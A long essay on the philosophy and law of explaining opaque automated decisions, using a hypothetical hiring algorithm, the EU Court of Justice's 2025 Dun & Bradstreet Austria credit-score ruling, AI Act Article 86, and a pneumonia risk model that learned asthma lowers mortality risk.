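Philosophers have proposed more general criteria for choosing between true causal explanations. To compare them, suppose that GOV-1 gives credit for scoring above 70 on a language test, and that an exchange year helps students only because they learn a language while away. One rejected applicant has never been abroad and scored 55. A score above 70 would have got her the job.

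Hitchcock and Woodward measure an explanation's depth by the what-if questions it can be used to answer. They think the most basic way to deepen an explanation is to include a factor that people had taken for granted. For example, someone who says "An exchange year would have helped" is assuming that the applicant would have gone to a country where she had to learn a language. But they also note that a deeper explanation can be less accurate. A rough rule about water and fertilizer may predict a plant's height better than a deeper theory of plant growth, and a rule of thumb about GOV-1 might similarly work better for ordinary applicants than a theory that covers everyone.

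In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) answers the objection that this standard always favours the most detailed explanation, such as a complete record of GOV-1's nodes. On his view, an explanation answers a what-if question only if it displays the answer, so that someone could read it off. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred, although he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows in principle. By this standard, the list of activated nodes explains very little, because it doesn't show what different answers would have led to. Woodward adds that an explanation can display a dependence even if no human can follow it. A printout with every calculation worked out might therefore pass his test, but it fails Vaassen's, which depends on what the applicant can grasp.

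Woodward also values stability, the extent to which a causal relationship holds when background conditions change. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that stability covers two virtues. A generalization has breadth if it holds in many circumstances, and guidance if it specifies the circumstances in which it holds. For example, pregnancy and smoking can both cause a blockage in the lungs by causing thrombosis, so a generalization about thrombosis is broader than one about pregnancy. Similarly, "a higher language score helps" is broader than "an exchange year helps", because people can learn languages in other ways. The broader claim is useful to an applicant who can't afford a year abroad. "An exchange year helps if you learn a language there" gives more guidance, which would be useful to someone choosing where to go.

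An explanation's breadth can conflict with how well it guides action. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually works for people with one variant of a gene. It cures some people with another variant and makes others worse, in a pattern too complicated to describe. The claim that the treatment works covers everyone it could cure, but a claim restricted to people with the first variant is safer to act on. Internships might affect GOV-1's decisions in the same way, usually helping engineers but helping some historians and harming others. Whether a historian should hear that internships help depends on how much risk she can accept.

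Depth gives us no reason to prefer the broader explanation. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, explanations that cite pregnancy and thrombosis let us answer different what-if questions, but neither lets us answer more of them. The same applies to explanations that cite the missing exchange year and the low language score.

Woodward's criterion of proportionality favours explanations that show more fully what an effect depends on. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, sees a scarlet target and pecks. The scarlet colour caused the pecking, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target, but this explanation omits that any other red would have had the same effect. Similarly, suppose GOV-1 rejects a man who has no degree, when any degree would have got him the job. If he hears only that a physics degree would have done so, he may spend years studying physics when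 he would rather have studied history.

A further criterion is whether an explanation applies in other situations. Hitchcock (2012) argues in *Portable Causal Dependence* that a central function of claims about what caused something is to point out dependences that people can use in new contexts. If banks also want people who speak a second language, the applicant has more reason to learn one, but the explanation of her rejection is no deeper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a generalization that explains a neural circuit in one kind of animal. If other animals turned out to have the same circuit, we would learn nothing more about what the circuit's behaviour depends on in the first kind.

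Portability can also affect how much detail an explanation should include. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, describes a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that can hold only 20 pounds. Proportionality seems to favour saying that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds. Hitchcock would instead state the actual weight and add a rule about which weights make the picture fall. The actual weight also affects the cost of shipping the picture and whether one person can lift it. In reply, Woodward agreed that the two-part explanation captures the dependence equally well, but maintained that we don't need more detail than a given effect depends on. The applicant has reason to side with Hitchcock, because she may be interested in several effects. If a university requires a language score of 60 and an embassy requires 85, she can compare her 55 with both. Knowing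 only that she scored 70 or less would not tell her whether she met the university's requirement.

We can't use any of these criteria to decide what to tell GOV-1's applicants until we know what they want to do with the explanation. Vaassen's standard assumes that they want to plan, so it does determine much of what they should be told.

### Testing GOV-1 from the outside

People don't need to know anything about GOV-1's nodes to look for ways its decisions depend on applicants' answers. Vaassen draws on a proposal by Tubella and colleagues to build a "glass box" around an AI system, which would monitor the system's inputs and outputs to detect violations of moral norms. For GOV-1, the box would only have to report how decisions vary with the answers.

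These reports would have to distinguish causes from correlations. Suppose GOV-1 accepts 70% of applicants with high grades and 20% of the rest, and does not use debate club membership. If 80% of debaters have high grades but only 40% of other applicants do, GOV-1 will accept 60% of debaters and 40% of the others. Anyone who looked only at these acceptance rates would wrongly conclude that debating helps.

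Vaassen suggests using standard algorithms, developed by Pearl and by Peter Spirtes and colleagues, that extract causal information from correlations. These algorithms require some assumptions about what could cause what, but we already know that the answers cause the decisions and not the reverse. Testers who can submit trial questionnaires can more simply take 10,000 real questionnaires, change only the answer about debating, and count how many decisions change. In this example, none would. This test intervenes on the questionnaire, though not on the applicant's life.

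Testing a sample is a good way to find robust dependences. If having a degree makes the difference for half of all applicants, about 5,000 of the 10,000 decisions will change when testers change that answer. But if only one applicant in 5,000 is a white woman with a foreign law degree, the sample will contain about two of them, and testers will probably not notice how much the accounting course helps. To find that out for a particular applicant, they would have to vary the answers on her own questionnaire.

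### Missing details and the smallest change

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has raised two worries about explaining systems from the outside. Such explanations leave out details of how the system reached its decision, which may be crucial, and because they are simpler than the system, they may be wrong about some cases. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, quotes Rudin's argument for the second worry, which is that an explanation completely faithful to a model would make the model itself unnecessary.

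Vaassen replies that every explanation of an event leaves out an enormous amount. If we rejected explanations of AI for that reason, we would be holding them to a much higher standard than other explanations. We should judge a method by whether it reliably gives the right explanations where people use it, and researchers have to investigate that case by case.

An explanation that names the wrong cause is a more serious problem than one that leaves out details. Peters imagines a system for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, where age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. A separate program attributes a prediction to the person's age, but the system used ethnicity. The explanation may seem reliable because it will often predict the system's outputs correctly. Testers could discover the mistake by changing the age and keeping the ethnicity the same. Methods that change one factor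 at a time are therefore less vulnerable to this problem than methods that look for a simple rule that fits past decisions.

Rudin prefers models that people can understand from the start, and thinks they may not always be less accurate. The GOV-1 example is consistent with this, because Vaassen assumes only that no other system selects better candidates. An understandable system might select candidates who are just as good, and the government would then have little reason to use GOV-1.

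Rudin's other worry is about methods that look for the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. The idea is sensible, since most people would rather take an evening course in business English than a full law degree. But how big a change is depends on the person. One mortgage applicant may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another ZIP code, while another may find it easier to move. A program that looks for the smallest change might minimize

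cost = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …,

where each d is the size of a change to one answer and each c is how hard that change is per unit. An exchange year may be easy for a single student and nearly impossible for a father of two. If the program uses the same values of c for both, it will give at least one of them bad advice.

Vaassen proposes offering people a variety of realistic options and letting them choose, but it is still unclear whether this is feasible. With thirty yes-or-no answers, there are 435 ways to change two of them and 4,060 ways to change three, so a complete list could easily overwhelm people. It might work better to let applicants mark the answers they can't or won't change, and show them only options that keep those answers the same.

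### People with other purposes

If we choose explanations for their value in planning, we will leave out some that other people need. Vaassen accepts that checking a system's reliability or fairness may require examining its inner workings, and treats this as a separate concern. An applicant can ignore her Twitter handle, but an auditor would want to know why it matters only for white women. Vaassen also suggests it may be justifiable not to tell applicants that expensive private universities improve their chances, because this would mostly help people who can afford them, but someone checking whether GOV-1 favours the rich would need that information.

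As with the tenant-screening rule, how transparent GOV-1 is to an applicant depends on her purpose. An applicant who learns that she needs a degree may want to get one, or she may want to argue that the job doesn't require it. The same explanation could be enough to help her plan but too little to support a complaint.

### What happens when everyone knows the criteria

Publishing the criteria may also make them less reliable. Suppose students learn that GOV-1 now gives a lot of credit for debating. They may join debate clubs to get a job rather than to learn to argue well. Vaassen points out that having many members who are less motivated may make the clubs worse at teaching the skills that made their members good candidates.

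In Hitchcock and Woodward's example, a plant's height depends on the amount of water it receives, but giving it a whole season's water on the last day won't make it tall. Likewise, the effect of joining a debate club on someone's skills may depend on why and how she joined, but GOV-1 has data only on whether she was a member.

At first, the explanation remains true, because joining still improves a student's chances with GOV-1. But GOV-1 will start selecting worse candidates, and the government may retrain it. If the new version gives no credit for debating, students who spent three years in a club will have planned around a dependence that disappeared before they could use it. A dependence is therefore useful for planning only if it lasts even when everyone knows about it. Language skills are probably safer than club membership, since a student who learns a language only to get a job can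 still speak it.

Publishing the criteria also can't improve everyone's chances of being hired if the number of jobs is fixed. If every applicant goes abroad for a year, none gains an advantage over the others. Applicants may still be better off knowing the criteria, because those who don't want to go abroad can look for another career.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries instead that experts who must explain their reasons to non-experts may stop using reasons that only experts can appreciate. Vaassen thinks something similar could happen with algorithms. If people insist on criteria they can follow, they may end up with less reliable systems. Trial questionnaires partly avoid this problem because they leave the system as it is, although the government might still be reluctant to keep a criterion it can't defend in public.

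### Whether human committees are any better

Human decision-makers are also often opaque. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people could be a double standard, since people rely on intuition and are frequently wrong about their own motives. Peters describes experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then received the other picture by sleight of hand. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Alex London has similarly argued that doctors use common treatments without fully understanding how they work.

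Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard is justified. Vaassen's argument doesn't depend on one, because it applies equally to humans. If a committee filled every government job and nobody could find out what it was looking for, students would have the same trouble planning their lives. Applicants don't need to know about the committee members' neurons or GOV-1's nodes.

Peters argues that people are sometimes more transparent than algorithms because giving a reason can change what they do next. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience and then hires someone else with none, people will criticize her for being inconsistent. She therefore has an incentive to act in line with the reason she gave, even if it wasn't her real reason the first time. In follow-ups to the experiment with faces, participants kept choosing the face they had been tricked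 into defending. In another study, people who received false feedback about their opinion of a policy often still held the new opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. A program that explains GOV-1's decisions doesn't influence GOV-1's later decisions in this way.

This could be very useful to a student, who cares more about future decisions than past ones. The size of the advantage is unclear, though, because Peters was not aware of any study comparing how well human and automated explanations predict later decisions. A recruiter's reasons are also less useful if someone else has her job by the time the student applies. And a committee may sincerely try to judge people only by their experience and still mark down those with foreign names.

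GOV-1 has an advantage of its own, since it will keep applying the same rule until someone changes it. The government could promise not to change the main criteria for five years, so that students could rely on them. But it would then have to keep those criteria even if students found ways to exploit them.

### When a lack of explanation may be justified

In *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, Lara (2025) accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle but argues that a lack of explanation may sometimes be justified. Opaque systems can be the most efficient way to distribute goods and services, and Lara thinks the demand for transparency should be somewhat flexible. Vaassen also denies that transparency should always take priority. On the autonomy argument, transparency is valuable as a means, so trade-offs are possible.

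Everyone benefits from a better civil service, including the people GOV-1 rejects, so GOV-1 might seem a good candidate for an exception. But efficiency can justify only the opacity it requires. The government may need a system whose inner workings nobody can follow, but that doesn't justify leaving students unaware that they need a degree if the government could find this out with trial questionnaires and tell them without changing GOV-1.

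A lack of explanation is easier to justify when people couldn't have planned for the decision anyway. If an opaque system decides which of two ambulances to send to an unconscious man, he may want an explanation later, especially if the ambulance was slow. But he couldn't have prepared for the decision even if he had known how the system works, whereas a student may spend years preparing for GOV-1.

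## A refused phone contract and the explanation the law requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that rates how likely people are to pay their bills. GOV-1's applicants can only argue that they deserve an explanation, but this customer had a legal right to one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them.

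*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment in her case, identifies her only as CK. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the scoring firm to explain. The firm had already sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to say no more. In October 2019, a federal court found that the firm had not told her enough. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision. Although the firm had told her nothing new, the city thought it had met its obligations and refused. She challenged the refusal before a court in Vienna, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm had to disclose. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025.

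The information the firm had given CK also seems to have been wrong. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, but the Viennese court saw clear signs that the firm had actually rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

A true statement about equal weighting would not have helped her much either. Suppose a firm rates four facts about each person from 0 to 100, averages the ratings, and fails anyone below 60. One woman gets 90 for her age, 80 for her district, 40 for her job and 10 for having lived at her address for less than two years. Her average is 55, so she fails. Knowing that the four facts have equal weight doesn't tell her which of them lowered her average most. If two years at the same address gets a rating of 50, she only has to wait to pass, because her average will then be 65.

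The Viennese court appointed an expert to decide what information CK needed. The expert listed the personal data behind her score, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different people receive the same value, among other things. With this information, the woman in the example could work out that two years at her address would be enough. The expert also wanted the firm to give CK the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account.

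### What the Court decided

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. A firm must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but the firm can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse for explaining nothing.

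For credit checks like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This answers a what-if question, and in the invented example it could be a single sentence about living at the same address for two years.

If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow a country to fix the outcome in advance, because the right balance can differ from case to case.

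Richard de la Tour, an Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the case, had asked for more. He thought a firm should describe how it weights its criteria, and people should be able to verify a "causal link" between the criteria and the result. AlgoSoc (2024), a research programme on algorithms and society, questioned how a short, simple explanation could let people verify that link. The judgment doesn't mention a causal link. De la Tour also suggested showing people anonymised examples of similar cases. These could answer what-if questions if the cases were similar enough. For example, if a neighbour with the same age and job passed after three years at her address, that would be good evidence that the address mattered.

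### Counterfactuals as a legal explanation

The Court's suggestion closely resembles a proposal that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made in 2017, although the judgment doesn't cite them. They recommended counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. Pamuk explains in *Beyond Transparency* why the idea became popular. Counterfactuals are easier to get out of an opaque system than reliable information about everything that influenced its decision. People without technical training can understand them, and a company can provide them without revealing its data or its model.

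In the same year, Wachter and Mittelstadt also argued, with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of automated decisions. The Court has now held that it does contain such a right, but it suggested a kind of explanation that Wachter and Mittelstadt had helped to popularize.

The ruling matches Vaassen's definition on several points. The Court treated an explanation as useful only if the person could understand it, and it rejected explanations with too much detail. It reasoned that people couldn't properly contest a decision unless they were "in a position to understand the reasons" for it. It objected specifically to complex formulas, so a short one might be acceptable. That would be sensible, given how much the two-factor formula helped people in the apartment experiments.

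The Court's phrase about how far a change would have mattered also covers more than a single counterfactual. A woman who hears only that two years at her address would have been enough doesn't know whether a better job would also have helped. If the firm tells her roughly how much each fact would have had to change, she begins to see the pattern in how those facts affect the decision. Buijsman found that most automated counterfactuals leave this pattern out.

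However, the Court said only that what-if information could be enough, not that every explanation has to include it. According to the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their data the firm used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the firm used those data. This addition matters because a program can use a fact without that fact ever changing a result, so a list of the data used may not identify the causes. Even if it does, the person still doesn't know how the result depends on them.

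An explanation of the score may also not explain the refusal. If the phone company, not the scoring firm, set a minimum of 60 points, the firm could fully explain why the woman scored 55 and she still wouldn't know how close she had come to getting the contract. In 2023 the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. This gives people a claim against the scoring firm, which usually knows the most about the score, but it doesn't guarantee that the firm will tell them the phone company's threshold.

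The law also has a different purpose. Vaassen wants people to be able to plan, while the Court's main concern was that they should be able to check their data, express their view of a decision and contest it. Someone who finds that the firm has recorded the wrong date of birth can demand a correction without knowing how age affects her score. The GDPR also helps people plan to some extent, because it requires organisations to provide information about the logic of automated decisions when they collect people's data, which may be long before they make a decision. But a teenager whose data no credit firm holds has no right to this information, even if she would like to know what will count when she applies for her first contract.

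### Four parties and one score

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, much the same as the three Vaassen mentions: secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and systems too complex for anyone to follow. Secrecy was probably the main one in CK's case, because the expert's list of factors, values and intervals suggests a points system that most adults could follow if they saw it. If the score had come from a large neural network, the firm could have sent her everything it had and still not have known how her address affected her score, unless it had run tests with altered data.

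CK, the phone company, the scoring firm and the court differed in what they could see, what they could understand and what they wanted to know. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses a bank's system for assessing loan applications to show how people's needs depend on their role:

- A clerk who enters the data has to know, for example, that the system expects dates of birth to start with the year.
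- The employee who decides on the loan has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk.
- The applicant has to know which factors contributed to the decision.
- A regulator has to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk.
- An engineer has to know which variables inside the system connect its inputs causally with its outputs, because she may have to change them.

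A credit score can therefore be transparent enough for a phone company that only needs to know whether the number is high or low. CK received a number too, but it didn't help her contest the refusal. The scoring firm had the access and expertise to explain the score, but it had a commercial interest in keeping its method secret. The Viennese court could demand information but needed an expert to tell it what to demand.

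Zednik argues that applicants and regulators mostly need to look at the people and circumstances that the data represent, rather than inside the program. An applicant wants to hear about her income rather than a variable called INCOME. That seems right, but Zednik also thinks that explaining why a system behaves as it does involves showing that it tracks a real pattern, such as a link between low income and unpaid loans. CK wouldn't need to know about such a pattern to grasp her score. A recent move can cause a low score even if people who have just moved pay their bills as reliably as everyone else. She would need to know about the real pattern only to argue that the firm shouldn't count recent moves against people.

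Some philosophers of technology define something as transparent to an audience for a given purpose if the audience can get and understand information that is relevant and sufficient for that purpose. This definition fits CK's situation well. A formula existed, but she couldn't get it. She could get the statement about equal weighting and probably understood it, but it wasn't sufficient for contesting the refusal.

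This definition deals with relevance more directly than Vaassen's, which needs a separate account of which causal explanations matter. But unlike Vaassen's, it doesn't require causal explanations. A credit system could be fully transparent for the purpose of checking one's address but completely opaque for getting a phone. Calling a system transparent without naming the purpose therefore seems misleading, especially when the company that owns the system chooses the purpose.

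### Whether a right to know puts people in a position to grasp

CK had a right to an explanation throughout the dispute, but for most of it she was hardly in a position to grasp one. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in her favour and the ruling of the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which only interpreted the law and left the Viennese court to decide the case. As with HadCM3, the definition of opacity needs some limit on effort, and years of litigation over a €10 phone contract would exceed any reasonable limit.

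Later customers may be better off. If the ruling leads firms to reliably answer each request within a month with a true and simple explanation, a customer who hasn't yet written to the firm is already in a position to grasp her score, because she only has to send a letter and read the reply. So the right can make credit scores more transparent even to people who never use it, if firms respect it.

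CK could understand the firm's explanation, but if it was false, she grasped nothing about why the phone company had turned her down. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to see the credit profile the firm had actually used, and to an explanation of why it differed from the result the firm had sent her. The Court didn't adopt the expert's proposal to let her check the firm's account against a list of other scores. A customer who receives a single what-if answer can't easily tell whether it is correct, and may find out only by waiting two years and applying again.

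A court or data protection authority can check on her behalf. When a firm claims a trade secret, the judge may see the whole formula and CK only a summary. The system would then be more transparent to the judge than to her. But she could learn from the summary how her score depended on her address, and she would have better grounds for believing the summary than if it came from the firm alone. If the judge let her see almost nothing, she would know that someone had examined the formula, but she wouldn't grasp her score any better than before.

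### A second right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, contains a separate right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

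According to Agent Liability EU's guide for companies, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that uses the system has to provide the explanation, not its developer. The guide also says that Article 86 applies even if a human makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made without a human. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, explains that the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud.

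Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, but it may be hard to use before December 2027. Shortly before it took effect, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. The amendment postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and the duties of their developers, until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scorers. The Act as a whole still became applicable on 2 August, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so its own date doesn't seem to have changed. But a company could argue that no system officially counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until then, developers also have no duty under the Act to give organisations using their systems the information they may need to explain a decision.

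As worded, Article 86 requires less than Vaassen's definition. A phone company might tell a customer that her credit score was decisive and that her address was one of the main elements. She would know some of the causes, but not how a different address would have affected the decision. Courts could interpret "meaningful" as they did under the GDPR and ask for what-if information here too.

### Reasons instead of causes

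Some philosophers think that causal explanations, however clear, are not what people most need. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, starts from the view that explanations of automated decisions are supposed to help people judge whether a decision was fair, protect their autonomy, and assess whether a system is harming society. Taylor accepts that we can explain a decision at least partly by identifying factors that made a difference to it, and that this is sometimes enough. For example, if a person learns that a bank refused her a loan because she had never borrowed before, she knows what to change.

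However, she may also want to know why her borrowing history made a difference. Perhaps it is good evidence that someone handles credit responsibly, or perhaps it merely goes with being rich. Her borrowing history made the difference either way, but the second basis seems less fair and could entrench inequality. Taylor concludes that people sometimes need a reason explanation, which gives the motives and justification behind a decision.

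This leads to three problems for a right to explanation. It isn't clear that anyone can reliably identify what made a difference in the most complex systems. It may not make sense to ask a program for its reasons, any more than to ask a cloud why it rained on us. And if organisations had to provide all these explanations, they would face far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever did. Taylor therefore recommends evaluating systems by their outcomes. If a credit system consistently favours the rich, we can object to it without knowing how it works.

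The doubt about complex systems is weaker than it looks, because testers can often study a system from the outside, as they could with GOV-1. A firm that controls its own scoring program can hardly say that it can't find out how two more years at the same address would affect the result.

Taylor is right that a scoring program has no motives of its own, but people decided to buy the program, to include addresses in it, and to require a credit check for a €10 contract. They had reasons for these decisions, which they can give and defend. Taylor anticipates this point and replies that companies usually keep such reasons hidden. That is a good argument for making companies disclose them, but it doesn't show that the reasons don't exist. Some of what the loan applicant wants to know is also causal. For example, she could ask whether a new system, trained without information about wealth, would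 still penalize people who had never borrowed. The answer would help her decide whether the bank's system was using borrowing history as a proxy for wealth.

Looking at outcomes is a good way to discover that a system treats whole groups unfairly, but it would have done very little for CK. Knowing how many people in Vienna fail credit checks would not have helped her understand why she had failed one or how to pass the next. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect people's autonomy.

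Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. The duties concern both knowledge and action. Suppose CK had paid every phone bill on time for ten years, and the phone company rejected her because of her district without looking at her payments. She could receive a perfect causal explanation and still complain that nobody had properly considered her.

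Her complaint would be justified, but she would first need to know what the decision was based on, like the job applicant who objects to the weight given to references.

Under the duty of consideration, it also matters what the phone company understands. If the company doesn't know what the score depends on, it can't tell whether the score reflects anything that sets CK apart from her neighbours. In that case, the system's opacity to the company may be a bigger moral problem than its opacity to CK.

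### Explanations that leave people dependent

Pamuk objects that explanations can give power to the people who provide them. She writes about government, and one of her examples is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to estimate the risk that a child will suffer harm at home. She imagines such a system giving parents counterfactual explanations. It might tell them to keep their house cleaner, give up alcohol or move if they want to keep their child. They could hardly refuse, even if they didn't understand how the change would help. Pamuk grants that a correct counterfactual lets people achieve more, but they have to take it on authority, so it also increases the state's power over them.

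This power includes choosing which counterfactual to give. Many different changes might reverse a decision, but existing methods usually produce only a few, and some of the best are designed to produce just one. Whoever designs the method therefore influences what people will do. Human officials also tell people what to change, but Pamuk thinks the problem is worse with algorithms because people can't argue with them in person and their advice is less likely to make sense. People who follow the advice also make the system's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

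Publishing more information creates a different kind of dependence, because most people need experts to interpret it. Allegheny County was unusually open about its tool, and researchers studied it closely. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, and found that staff had reduced these disparities by not always following the predictions. Another critic argued that the tool discriminated against the poor, and parents had no easy way to tell who was right.

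Pamuk proposes that governments should instead justify the system as a whole by explaining what they want it to achieve, which mistakes they consider worse, and who gains and loses from it. Her best example is the algorithm that the British government used to predict grades when it cancelled school exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Telling one of these students to improve her ranking at school would not have explained the policy behind her grade. When the government explained how its wish to prevent grade inflation had shaped the algorithm, the public could see who was responsible. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

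Much of the objection to counterfactuals applies only when people receive just one or two without a rule. Pamuk herself says that power over people's choices need not be a problem if explanations could be complete. Complete lists are unrealistic, but a short account of the main factors and their effects would let parents or customers compare several options and notice advice that makes no sense. Vaassen's proposal to offer people a variety of realistic options has the same advantage.

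Dependence on experts is harder to avoid. CK's case supports Pamuk on this point, since even the court had to appoint an expert. But the GDPR requires the firm to put the explanation in plain language, and an expert who reports to a court is more accountable than one who works for the firm. People rely on doctors and lawyers in much the same way. Pamuk also accepts that decisions can be easier to contest under transparency than under total opacity, as long as other institutions keep the experts in check.

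Justifying a system is also different from explaining an individual decision. The phone company could give the public an excellent defence of credit checks, pointing out that they keep prices down for everyone, and CK still wouldn't know why she had failed hers. Individual explanations can also provide evidence for public debate. If hundreds of customers learned that they would have passed with an address in another district, they would have good reason to ask the company why it was judging people by where they live.

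## A pneumonia risk model and the causes behind its scores

As with credit checks, explaining a risk score is different from explaining the event it predicts, and confusing the two in a hospital can lead to patients' deaths.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Outpatient care is cheaper and, for people at low risk, also safer. One of the project's datasets covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (about 11%) died. Each record contains 46 facts, including the patient's age, temperature, blood test results and any history of asthma.

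The researchers compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they scored 0.86, while logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient, scored 0.77. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, they were ahead by only about 0.02.

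Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. When the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule, the doctors thought it probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals considered pneumonia very dangerous for asthmatics and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek treatment sooner.

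A hospital that relied on this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home, without the care that had kept them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they didn't know what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. So they chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

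The researchers could have searched the networks for such patterns from the outside by changing one fact at a time in real records, as testers could do with GOV-1's questionnaires. With 46 facts, this isn't much work, and it would have exposed any simple effect of asthma. But there are also 1,035 pairs of facts, and a doctor would have to judge whether each effect made sense. Even then, the tests might have missed some patterns. For example, the researchers worried that the networks rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too receive aggressive treatment. The dataset doesn't record pregnancy, so testers could not have changed it.

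### Four questions about one patient

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues used the same data to train a model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up a term for each fact and for some pairs of facts:

total = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The total is the logarithm of the patient's odds of dying, so her probability of dying is 1/(1 + e^(−total)). The model has 56 terms, and a doctor can view each as a graph or a coloured map. The researchers trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843), two methods that combine many decision trees (0.846 and 0.849) and a version of the model without pairs (0.854).

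This model also learned that asthma lowers risk. It learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, patterns that went unnoticed in the 1990s project. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

Some invented figures can illustrate what someone might want explained. Suppose 11% of patients without asthma died and 8% of patients with asthma died, but 18% of those with asthma would have died without intensive care. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a model fitted to these records will subtract about 0.35 from the total of anyone with asthma. A woman with asthma whose baseline and other terms add up to −1 then gets a risk of 21%, compared with 27% if she did not have asthma.

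| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why is her score 21% and not 27%? | She has asthma, and the model subtracts 0.35 for it. |
| Why does the model subtract anything for asthma? | In the training records, asthmatics died less often than other patients. |
| Why did they die less often? | Doctors sent them to intensive care. |
| What puts this woman at risk of dying? | She has a serious infection, and her asthma makes it more dangerous. |

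A person can know some of these answers but not others. A new doctor who has studied the model's graphs can predict every score, but she may conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. The researchers who found the original rule knew that it came from the patients' records, but they had to ask doctors why fewer asthmatics had died. A lung specialist who has never seen the model knows how dangerous asthma is and how well intensive care works, but would probably expect the woman's score to be high.

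Vaassen defines opacity in terms of the causal explanations of a system's "outcomes", and the outcome here is the score. The asthma entry is one of its causes, since changing it would change the score. The training records are also a cause. If 18% of the asthmatics in them had died, the model would have added about 0.57 for asthma instead of subtracting 0.35, and the woman would have scored 39%. The care that asthmatics received is a cause too, because the records would have been different if doctors had treated them like everyone else.

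Doctors sent asthmatics to intensive care because asthma is dangerous, so the woman's score is low partly because her condition is serious. The last question in the table falls outside the definition only because it is about her risk of dying rather than her score. A model can therefore be fully transparent to someone who does not know what makes pneumonia deadly.

It seems right to leave this out of the definition, since otherwise no disease model could be transparent until medicine had explained the disease. But the example raises a problem for choosing relevant explanations. "Asthma lowered her score" is true, easy to understand and holds for nearly every patient, so it meets the standards that worked well for job applicants. Yet a doctor who heard only this might send the woman home. The doctor also needs to know about the intensive care, even though it is much further from the program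 than the asthma entry.

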